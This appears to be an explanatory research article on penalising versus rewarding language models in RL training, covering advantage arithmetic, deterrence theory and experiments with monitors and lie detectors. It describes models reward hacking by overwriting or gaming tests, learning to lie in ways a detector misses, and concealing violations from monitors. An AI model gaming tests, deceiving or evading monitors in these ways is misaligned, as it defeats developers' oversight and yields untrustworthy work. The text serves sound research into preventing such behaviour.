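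The choice also matters more when a model trains on stored responses, such as those from an older version of itself. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), a baseline does change the average update in this case. Shifting the baseline to give every stored response some extra reward works like adding supervised fine-tuning on those responses, which keeps the model close to them.

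Penalties are riskier on stored responses than on fresh ones. When *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, accuracy under the simplest method dropped substantially as the training responses became more out of date. The paper attributes the drop to how such methods handle negatively rewarded responses. This is likely because a penalty on fresh responses stops when the model stops producing them, but a stored response stays in the data, so training can keep making it less likely. A developer with an archive of old violations should therefore be wary of simply giving each one a score of −1.

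### Where the probability goes

A reward that makes one response more likely must make some other response less likely, and a penalty does the reverse. Zhu and colleagues worked out which other responses gain or lose probability.

A language model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Write π_c for the probability of the token it chose, π_v for the probability of any other token, and R for the score, which is +1 or −1. Training then changes the logits in proportion to

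- R × π_c × (1 − π_c) for the chosen token, and
- −R × π_c × π_v for every other token.

A reward raises the chosen token's logit and lowers every other logit. A penalty does the opposite, and the logits of tokens the model already favours rise the most.

The same formulas apply to a choice between whole responses. Suppose the coding model edits the tests 60% of the time, writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers 30% of the time, and fixes the bug 10% of the time. The table shows the change in each logit and the new probability after one update under three rules. The update is far larger than in real training so that the effect is visible.

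| Response | Start | Reward test edits | Penalise test edits | Reward honest fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the tests | 60% | +0.24 → 68.9% | −0.24 → 50.4% | −0.06 → 58.5% |
| Recognise the tests | 30% | −0.18 → 22.6% | +0.18 → 38.3% | −0.03 → 30.2% |
| Fix the bug | 10% | −0.06 → 8.5% | +0.06 → 11.3% | +0.09 → 11.3% |

Penalising test edits makes them much rarer, but most of the lost probability goes to the other way of cheating. That cheat started out three times as likely as the honest fix, so its logit rises three times as much. The gap in probability is even wider, with the other cheat gaining 8.3 percentage points and the honest fix gaining 1.3. Rewarding honest fixes increases them just as much and leaves the other cheat almost unchanged, but it barely reduces test edits.

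So a penalty's side effects depend on the model's second most likely behavior. If the honest fix had started at 30% and the other cheat at 10%, the same penalty would have worked very well.

Zhu and colleagues see two other advantages of penalties in the formulas. First, a penalty has little effect on a token that the model is almost certain to choose, so training on wrong answers does not wipe out basic grammar. But this also makes a penalty weak against a violation that the model is almost certain to commit. The push against the violation is about 0.01 when its probability is 99%, compared with 0.25 at 50%. Second, training on penalties alone stops once the model no longer makes the mistake. This protects the model from overfitting, but nothing reinforces the good behaviour from then on.

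Training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it less safe. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes a case that used DPO on pairs of responses, with refusals preferred. DPO raises the probability of the preferred response only relative to the other, so the probability of both can fall. In this case, probability moved from refusals to answers that carried out the unsafe requests.

### Training with only rewards or only penalties

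Zhu and colleagues tested their analysis by splitting ordinary training in two. They trained one model only on its correct answers, each scored +1, and another only on its wrong answers, each scored −1. They had to switch off the usual normalisation because it cancels identical scores.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that already specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 problems. They then measured the percentage of test problems that it solved at least once in a given number of attempts. On the MATH benchmark, the results were:

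| Training | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their usual weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

The model trained only on penalties for wrong answers did slightly better on a single attempt than the model trained only on rewards for correct ones. With 256 attempts, the reward-only model did worse than it had before training, because it had concentrated on a few ways of solving problems and lost others that sometimes worked. The penalty-only model kept those other approaches.

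The advantage of rewards on a single attempt is small and did not hold everywhere. On AIME 2025, a harder competition, the model trained with rewards alone solved 11.6% of problems in one attempt, and the model trained with penalties alone solved 10.0%. With 256 attempts, the penalty-trained model did better, solving 53.3% compared with 43.3%. Penalties also did better on a second model, Qwen3-4B, which rewards alone did not improve.

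The loss of variety seems fairly general. Researchers measure variety by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options. *EntroPIC* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, training only on correct answers lowers entropy and training only on wrong answers raises it. *EAPO* (2026) found the same pattern on open-ended questions, where rewards alone also shortened responses and penalties alone lengthened them.

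High entropy is not a goal in itself, though. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points to training methods that ended with some of the lowest entropy and some of the highest accuracy. Entropy can rise because a model words the same solution in more ways or makes a wider range of mistakes.

Whether penalties alone work depends heavily on the model. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Rewards alone and penalties alone each improved the performance of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Zhu and colleagues used, but each worsened the performance of a model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning.

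The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed with either rewards or penalties alone, but in different ways. With rewards, its responses got shorter until it was guessing answers without reasoning, because the reward depended only on the final answer. With penalties, it kept moving away from its most likely words until some of its output was garbled. Using both improved all three models.

Zhu and colleagues also found that training on penalties alone for hundreds of updates made their model worse. Keeping a small amount of reward prevented this. They got their best results when rewards had a tenth of the weight of penalties, while Tang and colleagues got theirs with half the weight. The right ratio probably varies between models and tasks, but both teams did best with a mixture that weighted penalties more heavily than rewards.

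Findings on speed are less consistent. *EAPO* found that scores rose faster with penalties than with rewards, but Tang and colleagues found that weighting penalties more heavily slowed progress during training.

### Which mistakes are worth penalising

Some wrong answers teach a model more than others. Hamdan and Yuret studied this in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), using multiple-choice science questions. Their base model answered 60% correctly. Fine-tuning it on correct answers raised this to 66%, and adding wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of the jump came from the first few hundred wrong answers.

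The researchers trained a separate copy of the model to produce wrong answers, then scored each option by how much more likely it was under the ordinary model than under the copy. This was not a penalty in the usual sense, and the method can choose among listed options but can't easily write new text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that wrong answers contain useful information, but weaker evidence about what happens when training subtracts points for them.

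Near misses were the most useful wrong answers. For the question of which substance is a compound, "salt water" was more useful than an unrelated phrase about playing the piano, though unrelated phrases still raised accuracy to about 70%. Training on correct answers alone had hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, found something similar with a more standard method. They trained one model to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, then used these as the rejected responses in DPO. This improved models already trained with reinforcement learning, one of them by about 2% on average. No other source of rejected responses they tried improved all three of their models.

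If the same holds for rules, penalising a model for deleting a whole test file would teach it less than penalising it for writing code that looks like a fix but works only on the tested inputs. But a monitor is more likely to miss a violation the more closely it resembles honest work.

### A penalty for invalid output

Few experiments change only whether bad output scores zero or below zero. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) reports one, using models that turn written descriptions of business procedures into flowcharts. A valid flowchart scored between 0 and 1, based on how well it followed the notation's rules, how readable it was and how closely it matched a reference version. A flowchart was invalid if software could not read it or it was trivially small, and it then scored −1 in one condition and 0 in the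 other.

Because valid flowcharts had a range of scores, changing the invalid score from 0 to −1 did more than shift the scores uniformly. Suppose a group of four contains valid flowcharts scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and one invalid one. Lowering the invalid flowchart's score from 0 to −1 barely changes its advantage, from −1.70 to −1.72, but it shrinks the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid flowcharts from 0.57 to 0.26. In this kind of training, the penalty mostly reduces how much the model learns from differences among the valid outputs.

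The change had no significant effect on the quality of the flowcharts from Llama 3.1 8B. It had a large effect on Qwen 2.5 14B, where both versions had first learned from example flowcharts:

| Qwen 2.5 14B | Invalid output scores −1 | Invalid output scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid flowcharts, out of 105 | 101 | 104 |
| Following the notation's rules | 0.888 | 0.750 |
| Readability | 0.923 | 0.964 |
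| Match with the reference | 0.567 | 0.547 |

Without the penalty, Qwen produced almost the same simple structure for every description. The structure was easy to read and nearly always valid, but it broke about a quarter of the notation's rules.

Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept Qwen's flowcharts varied by forcing the model to produce valid ones for many kinds of description. This does not fit the figures well, since Qwen produced slightly more valid flowcharts without the penalty. The researchers also suggest that the penalty made no difference to Llama because the model had already learned to avoid invalid output, but before reinforcement learning only 36 of Llama's 105 flowcharts were valid, against 78 of Qwen's. Another possible explanation, based on the arithmetic above, is that small differences in quality had more influence without the penalty, so training pushed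 Qwen harder towards whatever easy design scored well.

The experiment may also be noisier than its significance tests suggest, because each condition had a single training run. Two of the reward functions were mathematically identical, yet when training started from the original Llama, one led to 39 valid flowcharts and the other to 88. The effect on Qwen is more believable, because removing the penalty also lowered Qwen's rule-following score from 0.875 to 0.784 when training started from the original model. Still, the penalty did not make the fault it targeted less common, and changed something else instead.

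### From correct answers to rules

Almost all of these experiments measured whether answers were correct or well made, so we can only infer how the results apply to rule-following. The advantage of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts probably does not carry over. It is useful when somebody can check the attempts and keep the good one, but a rule has to hold on every attempt. A model that breaks a rule 1% of the time has about a 92% chance of breaking it at least once in 256 attempts. The variety that penalties preserve could therefore be a disadvantage if it includes unusual violations.

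The analysis of where probability goes is more likely to carry over to other tasks, because it follows from how the model computes probabilities. A penalty discourages one response without indicating a better one. In mathematics, a capable model's second choice is often the right answer, which may be why penalties alone worked so well on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A coding model penalized for editing tests might fix the code instead, but it might also find another shortcut or stop attempting hard bugs.

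Rewarding a model teaches it what to do, but may teach it too narrowly. If most of the rewarded repairs are small changes to a single file, the model may learn to make that kind of change. It would leave the tests alone on bugs that can be fixed this way, but its behaviour on a bug that needs a larger repair would be hard to predict. Qwen3-8B-Base narrowed in this way when it learned to give bare answers. Narrowness is less of a problem for a rule with only one right response, such as always asking permission before deleting a file.

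A developer can get some idea of what a penalty will do before using it. A penalty shifts probability from the punished responses mainly to others the model already favours, so the developer can collect a few hundred responses from the current model, set aside the violations the monitor would catch, and read the rest. If most of these are honest repairs, a penalty should mostly produce more of them. If most are other shortcuts or empty attempts, the developer also needs to reward honest repairs, and probably needs a better monitor.

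## Setting the detection rate and the size of the penalty

Monitors miss some violations, so a developer who uses penalties has to decide what share of violations the monitor must catch and how large the penalty should be. A short calculation gives the lowest workable detection rate for any size of penalty. The calculation works well if the monitor's mistakes are random. But if the monitor regularly misses certain kinds of violations, a model can learn to commit those, and the calculated minimum is far too low.

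### The break-even detection rate

Suppose a violation scores g points more than compliance if the monitor misses it, and L points less than compliance if the monitor catches it. If the monitor catches a share p of violations, the average violation scores

(1 − p) × g − p × L

relative to compliance. Compliance scores higher when this is negative, which is when

p > g / (g + L).

| Loss when caught (L), relative to the gain when missed (g) | Break-even detection rate |
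|---|---|
| Half as large | 67% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 33% |
| 4 times as large | 20% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

The break-even rate also depends on how often the model succeeds honestly. Suppose the coding model scores 1 for passing the tests, 0 for failing and −1 for a test edit that the monitor catches. If its honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, they average 0.2 points. Compared with that average, a missed test edit gains 0.8 points and a caught one loses 1.2, so the monitor must catch more than 40% of edits to make them score worse than honest work. If honest attempts succeed half the time, the break-even rate falls to 25%, and at a 90% success rate it is only 5%. A monitor and penalty that deter test edits on easy bugs can therefore fail to deter them on hard ones.

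Easier problems seem to make cheating less likely to take over. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the tests. With no monitor, cheating took over in every run on the hardest set, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%. On the easiest set, where it started at 49%, cheating took over in 60% of runs.

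### Certainty and severity of punishment

The break-even rule is a simple case of an economic theory of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. Becker wrote the expected value of an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

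where p is the chance of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is how much the person values a given amount. For somebody who values every dollar equally, this comes down to Y − pf. The offence then stops paying when p exceeds Y/f, which is the same rule as above, with g = Y and L = f − Y.

A "risk-neutral" person cares only about the average result, so halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment makes no difference to them. Catching people is expensive, so Becker concluded that if all offenders were risk-neutral, the cheapest policy would be a tiny chance of an enormous punishment. The equivalent in training would be to check one response in a thousand and subtract thousands of points for a violation.

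According to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice, the certainty of being caught deters crime far more than the punishment does. A review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the strongest deterrent, followed by its speed and then its severity. Becker knew that judges had observed something similar, and showed that this fits his theory only if offenders, on balance, like risk.

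The criminologist Daniel Nagin argues more narrowly in *Deterrence* that the evidence for certainty is almost entirely about the chance of being caught, with little about the chance of prison after an arrest. Nagin picks out five convincing studies of the threat of prison. In a randomised trial, the imminent threat of even a short time in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could bring 25 years or more in prison, had a moderate effect, with arrest rates about 20% lower among people with two strikes than among similar people with one. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect, and two studies found no clear drop in offending when young people reached the age at which they faced adult courts.

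The evidence on policing is more consistent. When German soldiers arrested Denmark's entire police force in 1944, street crimes such as robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which depends less on visible policing, rose less. In a randomised experiment, doubling police patrols at high-crime locations cut calls about crime by 6–13%.

Nagin concludes that making an already long sentence longer deters very little, although the consequence still has to be unpleasant enough to matter. One possible reason is that arrest itself has unpleasant effects, such as the disapproval of family and friends, whatever the sentence.

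That explanation does not apply to a language model in training, which has no family to disappoint. A more basic difference is that the studies mostly concern threats, which can influence people who have never been punished, whereas a training penalty changes a model only when it is applied to a response. The certainty of a penalty still matters more than its severity for many models, but this is because of how training works.

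### Why a larger penalty cannot replace detection

A rare penalty gives a model few chances to learn from it. If the monitor catches one test edit in a thousand, the model may receive hundreds of rewards for editing tests before its first penalty. By then it may edit tests almost every time, and a penalty has little effect on a response that the model is almost certain to give.

GRPO adds another problem, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which limits the effect of a large penalty. Suppose the coding model writes eight responses to a hard bug. Seven are honest failures that score 0, and one is a test edit. If the monitor misses the edit, the edit scores 1 and gets an advantage of +2.65. If the monitor catches it, the edit gets an advantage of −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 point or 1,000. The monitor therefore has to catch more than half of such edits for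 training to discourage them on average. With a penalty of 9 points, the break-even rule would have set that minimum at 10%.

Penalty size matters more in a mixed group, but only up to a point. The next table covers a group with two honest fixes, three honest failures, two test edits that the monitor missed and one that it caught. Fixes and missed edits each score 1, and failures score 0.

| Score of the caught edit | Advantage of a fix or missed edit | Advantage of an honest failure | Advantage of the caught edit |
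|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
| −10 | +0.50 | +0.21 | −2.62 |
| −100 | +0.39 | +0.36 | −2.65 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 points strengthens the push against the caught edit by about a third, but raising it from 10 to 100 adds almost nothing. As the penalty rises from 1 to 100, the difference in advantage between a fix and a failure shrinks from 1.44 to 0.03, so training gives the model almost no information about which honest attempts worked.

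Wong and colleagues tried penalties worth half, one and two times the reward for a correct answer. Larger penalties and more sensitive monitors suppressed cheating better, and small or infrequent penalties did not suppress it at all. But when the penalty was twice the reward and grew with the monitor's suspicion score, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers in 40% of runs. A developer therefore has reason to make the penalty about as large as the reward it has to outweigh, then put further effort into detection.

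Training methods that don't divide by the standard deviation keep the full size of a penalty. A penalty ten times larger then pushes the model ten times as hard, but in rare, very large updates. No penalty is large enough to deter a kind of violation that the monitor never catches, because when p is zero, the average gain is g whatever the value of L.

### What a threat costs when everyone obeys

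One argument for penalties comes from law and economics. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci point out in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (2013) that a lawmaker gives a reward when people comply and imposes a punishment when they do not, so if everyone obeys, the punishment is never used. Their earlier paper, *Carrots, Sticks, and the Multiplication Effect* (2010), adds that an unused punishment can back up another threat, while each act of compliance uses up a reward.

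In training, a reward is only a number, so giving it takes no work, but finding out which responses deserve it does. If people have to confirm every reward for compliance, their work grows with the number of honest responses, whereas confirming only penalties takes less work as violations become rare, although the monitor still has to read every response.

Checking only a sample of cases also makes rewards and penalties work differently. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci give the example of a building contract meant to make finishing on time worth $9 more to the builder than finishing late. If inspectors check only 10% of builders, the bonus or penalty has to be $90.

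| Contract | Builder finishes on time | Builder finishes late |
|---|---|---|
| $100, with a $90 penalty for lateness | $100 | $100 if unchecked, $10 if checked |
| $91, with a $90 bonus for punctuality | $91 if unchecked, $181 if checked | $91 |

Under both contracts, punctual builders average $100 and late ones $91, but the penalty makes pay unpredictable for the late builders, while the bonus makes it unpredictable for the punctual ones. Similarly, if people check 10% of a model's repairs and reward the honest ones, most honest repairs get the same score as a violation. If they instead penalise the violations they find, every honest repair gets the same score. The penalty therefore gives a less noisy signal when most responses are honest.

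The comparison with law is limited because a model doesn't learn from a penalty that training never applies. If it never edits a test during training, the penalty for test edits has no effect on it, and it may still edit one when a new situation makes that attractive.

De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci prefer rewards when the lawmaker doesn't know what each person can do, because punishments would then fall on people who couldn't comply. By the same reasoning, a penalty is better suited to the rule "do not edit the tests", which a model can always follow, than to the instruction "fix this bug", which it may be unable to carry out.

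### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a model trains against an imperfect monitor. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

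Cundy and Gleave wanted to simulate a developer who has two groups of people judging answers. The cheaper group can't spot lies and tends to prefer them, while the expensive group can spot them and strongly prefers the truth. Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector on 5% of the data. The detector was a simple statistical classifier that used the language model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer was deceptive. In the simulated process, the expensive judges review only the answers the detector flags.

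No people took part in this judging. Cundy and Gleave simulated it by giving an undetected lie a score of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. They then turned the scores into preferences with a standard formula, in which the chance of preferring a lie with score R_lie to the truth is

exp(R_lie) / (exp(R_lie) + exp(1)).

An undetected lie wins about 73% of the time. A detected lie wins about 12% of the time according to the formula, although the paper's text gives 5%. Cundy and Gleave's own summary, *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), matches the formula, giving the truth an 88% chance of beating a detected lie.

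They used these preferences to train Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. With DPO, they trained it directly on the stored pairs of answers. With GRPO, they first trained a reward model to predict the preferences, then used it to score new answers from Llama. Another language model judged whether the final answers were lies, and its judgements matched human ones 91% of the time.

An undetected lie scores 1 point more than the truth, and a detected lie scores 2 points less. The break-even detection rate is therefore 1/(1 + 2), or one third. With a detector that catches 60% of lies, a lie should average 0.2 points, compared with 1 for the truth, so a model that maximises its average score should be honest.

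It was not. Once the detection rate fell below roughly 70–75%, GRPO models lied in over 85% of their answers. The switch was abrupt, and above that range the share of lies fell as low as 7%. Three of the trained models show the contrast:

| Training method | Detection rate during training | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers, often because the background facts said that outsiders were forcing it to. Training against a good detector therefore made the model more honest, while training against a mediocre one made it much less honest.

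### Why one third was not enough

The break-even rule assumes a fixed detection rate, but the rate is an average over the lies in a particular set of answers. A detector usually catches some kinds of lies better than others, so a model that tries out many answers can move towards the kinds the detector misses more often.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of common lies and 20% of a rarer kind that makes up a tenth of all lies at the start. Using Cundy and Gleave's scores:

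| | Share of lies at the start | Detection rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common lies | 90% | 95% | −0.85 |
| Rarer lies | 10% | 20% | 1.40 |
| Truth | – | – | 1.00 |

The detector initially catches 87.5% of lies, far above one third. But the rarer lies score better than the truth, so training makes them more common. As they replace the others, the overall detection rate falls towards 20%, even though the detector has not changed. Compliance is the best policy only if the detection rate exceeds g/(g + L) for every kind of violation the model can find, not just on average.

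In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, when models lied, they almost never triggered the detector used in their training. Wong and colleagues found supporting evidence when they compared real monitors with monitors of similar accuracy that made purely random mistakes. The monitors with random mistakes gave results in line with the expected scores, and the real ones did worse.

A detection rate of 90% worked even though the detector still missed some lies. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the data contained too few missed lies for the reward model to learn what they had in common. They tested a second reward model, trained on the exact scores instead of noisy preferences. With its more precise feedback, the language model needed a better detector to stay honest. This result fits their explanation, but they doubt that it fully explains such a sudden change.

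The 70–75% figure therefore can't be assumed safe for other systems. A more capable learner might work out what a detector misses from fewer examples, which would raise the required rate, but the detectors were also slightly more accurate on larger models. Cundy and Gleave compared trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size, but current leading models are far more capable than these.

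### Less exploration and a shorter leash

DPO models lied much less than GRPO models at most detection rates. *Avoiding AI Deception* reports that they lied about half as often on average and never in more than 65% of answers. Their rate of lying rose gradually as the detector got worse.

DPO learns from a fixed collection of answers, so the model can't try a new kind of lie and find out whether it works. It mostly learns how often lies are the preferred answer in the data. If a model copied that rate, it would lie in about 23% of answers at a detection rate of 82%. The DPO model in the table lied less often, in 15% of answers.

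The KL term keeps a model close to its starting point. In GRPO with a detection rate of about 68%, strengthening the term from zero to 0.5 cut the share of lies from as much as 95% to about 25%. It had much less effect with a detection rate of about 91%, and it made no significant difference to DPO.

A KL term keeps a model near its starting point, so it preserves honesty only if the model was honest at the start. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the term only delayed cheating, perhaps because their model had already learned to cheat before the run began.

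Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90% on the kind of material the model will see, a method such as DPO that does not encourage exploration, and a strong KL term tied to a trusted, honest model. They also recommend keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the one used in training. Some of this advice is hard to follow, because developers use methods like GRPO so that models can explore and find better solutions, and a strong KL term limits useful changes along with harmful ones. The experiment can't show how much performance a developer would give up, because the dataset has no measure of how helpful an honest answer is.

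### When penalties teach concealment

Penalising a model for violations that a monitor flags can teach it to hide them instead of stopping. This is a serious objection to penalties, because the model would still break the rule without the monitor detecting it.

But concealment is not inevitable. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, a good detector produced mostly honest models, even though the scoring favoured any lie it missed. Lu and colleagues also got an honest model once they based the penalty on what the code did when it ran. A model learns to conceal violations only if, during training, it comes across a kind that scores well and escapes the monitor.

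Training on a monitor's verdict is dangerous whether the verdict is scored as a reward or a penalty. GRPO ignores uniform shifts in the scores, so a bonus for every response that passes the monitor creates the same incentive as an equal penalty for every response that fails.

Concealment can also be incomplete. The GRPO model that lied in 93% of its answers kept most of those lies below the detector's threshold, but many still looked more suspicious than truthful answers. A stricter threshold would have caught more lies but also flagged more honest answers.

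### The cost of false alarms

A developer can usually raise the detection rate by making the monitor quicker to flag things, at the price of more false alarms. For Cundy and Gleave's detector, the exchange looked roughly like this:

| False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 68% |
| 1% | 91% |
| Over 10% | Over 99% |

Going from 68% to 91% was cheap. Catching nearly all of the remaining lies meant flagging more than one honest answer in ten.

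Even a low false alarm rate becomes a problem when violations are rare. Suppose a monitor catches 91% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest responses. If half of 10,000 responses break the rule, the monitor correctly flags 4,550 and wrongly flags 50. If training then reduces violations to 1% of responses, the monitor correctly flags 91 of the next 10,000 and wrongly flags 99, so slightly more than half of the penalties fall on honest responses.

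False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because they lower the average score of honest responses. If every flag subtracts the same amount, and the monitor wrongly flags a share q of honest responses, the rule becomes

p − q > g / (g + L).

In a case like this, Wong and colleagues gave their model 0.5 points for code that ran and 3 more for passing the tests, and deducted 3 points if a monitor flagged it for cheating. Cheating earned 3.5 points before penalties, but averaged only 0.8 with a monitor that caught 90% of it. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and would have averaged 1.55 points without false alarms. A 10% false alarm rate reduced this to 1.25, which was still more than cheating earned. For honest attempts to score higher on average, the detection rate had to exceed the false alarm rate by more than 65 percentage points, and here the gap was 80.

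Cundy and Gleave recommend setting monitors to catch more violations and accepting the extra false alarms. This is reasonable if someone reviews the flags or if a wrong penalty does little harm, but it may backfire if every flag automatically leads to a penalty. They tried automatic penalties in a smaller experiment, and the results were similar to those of their main experiment up to a detection rate of about 90%. Above that, false alarms became common and lying increased again. One possible reason is that the wrongly flagged answers gave the model extra information about the detector. False alarms also weaken the incentive to tell the truth, but this is unlikely to be the cause, since the truth would still have scored much better than the average lie. The result is preliminary, and a single model that lied unusually often may account for much of it.

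Human review avoids most wrong penalties, and a lie detector makes it affordable. Cundy and Gleave consider a case with 120,000 answers, of which 10% are lies, and enough money for 18,000 expensive checks. Random checks would catch 15% of the lies. A lie would then score about 1.5 points on average, compared with 1 for a truthful answer, so training would favor lying. The developer could instead use 3,000 checks to find 300 lies, train a rough detector on them, and use the other 15,000 checks to review every answer it flags. About 5,400 of those flags would be false alarms, but the reviewers would catch 80% of the lies, and the average lie would score −0.4. These results hold only as long as the model does not learn which lies the detector misses.

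## What to do with a caught violation: penalise it, discard it or permit it

When a monitor flags a response, the developer can lower its score or leave it out of training. A third option, inoculation prompting, permits the behaviour in advance, so there is nothing to punish. Each option gives the model a different signal, even if the monitor never makes a mistake.

### How each choice changes the advantages

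Suppose the coding model writes eight responses to one bug. Two are honest fixes, four are honest failures, and two are test edits that the monitor catches. A fix scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The GRPO advantages depend on whether the developer penalises, discards or permits the test edits.

| Treatment of the test edits | Honest fix | Honest failure | Test edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the full reward (1) | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
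| Score like a failure (0) | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Score below a failure (−1) | +1.41 | 0.00 | −1.41 |
| Drop before averaging | +1.41 | −0.71 | none |

A score of −1 discourages test edits more than twice as strongly as a score of 0 and leaves honest failures alone. Discarding the edits means training neither encourages nor discourages them.

The choice matters more when the model cannot fix the bug. Suppose the group contains six honest failures and two test edits. If the monitor misses both edits, each gets an advantage of +1.73. If it catches both, scoring them 0 or discarding them leaves all the remaining responses with the same score, so the model learns nothing from the group. Only a score below 0 discourages the edits, and a score of −1 gives each an advantage of −1.73.

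*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a pass scores *a* and a failure scores *b*, scoring caught cheats at 2*b* − *a* exactly reverses every advantage in a group containing only cheats and failures. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, that score is −1.

### The test-overwriting experiment

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared penalties, screening and inoculation prompting on one task in *Steering RL Training*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 992 medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each prompt stated that a function called run_tests() would check the solution. It did not state that the model could replace this function by writing its own with the same name.

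Before training, the model tried the loophole in 0.09% of responses. With no countermeasure, the model found it in every run within about 80–100 steps. The trained models cheated on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% they solved the problem but still replaced the tests. Some of their test functions did nothing, and others printed the results without checking them.

The researchers ran each countermeasure three times. They first used a perfect monitor, which ran the real tests and flagged any response that passed only its own tests. With this monitor, penalties reduced cheating to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Models trained with either countermeasure also solved more problems than a model trained with no loophole. The researchers did not expect this improvement and could only guess at the reason.

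Some cheating survived screening even though training never used a successful cheat. The monitor did not flag responses that solved the problem and also replaced the tests, so these kept their full reward. Replacing the tests became more common during the screening runs, and cheating slowly rose with it. There was little or no such rise under penalties. A penalty discourages everything in a flagged response, including the code that replaces the tests, whereas screening removes the flagged examples of that code and leaves the rewarded ones.

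### What happened with weaker monitors

Real monitors make mistakes, so the researchers also tried four imperfect ones. They made two by randomly flipping some of the perfect monitor's verdicts, so that one was right 90% of the time and the other 70%. The third was a probe, which reads the model's internal activity as Cundy and Gleave's lie detector did, and the fourth was a language model acting as judge.

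At 90% and 70% accuracy, penalties reduced cheating more than screening did, but they also harmed the model's coding more. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, yet none of the runs that used it for penalties ended in cheating, while cheating took over in one screening run with the same probe. The judge was right only about half the time, mostly because of false alarms, though it still caught 85–95% of cheats. Penalties based on its verdicts gave some protection, but two of its three screening runs ended in cheating.

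Across all five monitors, with three runs per monitor, cheating rose above 20% in 4 of 15 screening runs and 1 of 15 penalty runs. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the direction expected from the advantages.

Most runs either stayed almost free of cheating or jumped to a rate of 40–60%, so averages over three runs can mislead. Cheating averaged 15% under penalties from the 90% accurate monitor, but only one of the three runs had jumped to a high rate.

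Screening harmed coding performance less than the penalty did. At the same monitor accuracy, the screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems (confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). This is probably because a false alarm under a penalty teaches the model to avoid some piece of honest code, while under screening it only wastes an example.

### Why some runs broke down

The penalty run that failed shows why the score of a caught cheat should be compared with the score of an honest failure. The 3-point penalty reduced a caught cheat's score from 3.5 to 0.5, the same as an honest failure. Because the monitor caught only 90% of cheats, cheating still earned 0.8 points on average. On a problem the model could not solve, an honest attempt earned only 0.5, so training still favoured cheating there. The penalty had seemed to meet the deterrence condition because honest attempts earned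 more than 0.8 on average across all problems. *Steering RL Training* calculates that a 4-point penalty would have lowered the average score for cheating to −0.1. A larger penalty would also take more from honest responses that the monitor wrongly flagged.

Screening failed for a different reason. In one run, the probe flagged more than half of the responses, which left few to train on, and the cheats it missed made up a large share of those.

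A made-up group of 16 responses shows how this can happen. The monitor catches twelve cheats and misses one, and the other three responses are honest failures. The last column adds up the advantages of all the cheats.

| Treatment of caught cheats | Missed cheat | Each caught cheat | All cheats together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score like a failure (0) | +3.87 | −0.26 | +0.77 |
| Score below a failure (−1) | +2.89 | −0.54 | −3.54 |
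| Drop before averaging | +1.73 | none | +1.73 |

The monitor catches 12 of the 13 cheats (92%), but training still encourages cheating overall unless caught cheats score below failures. Screening gives the worst result because nothing offsets the one cheat that gets through.

### Longer runs and stronger signals

In their 2026 follow-up, Wong and colleagues revised some of these findings. They ran each condition ten times instead of three, and for 400 steps instead of 200. This time, most runs with ordinary probe or judge penalties ended in cheating.

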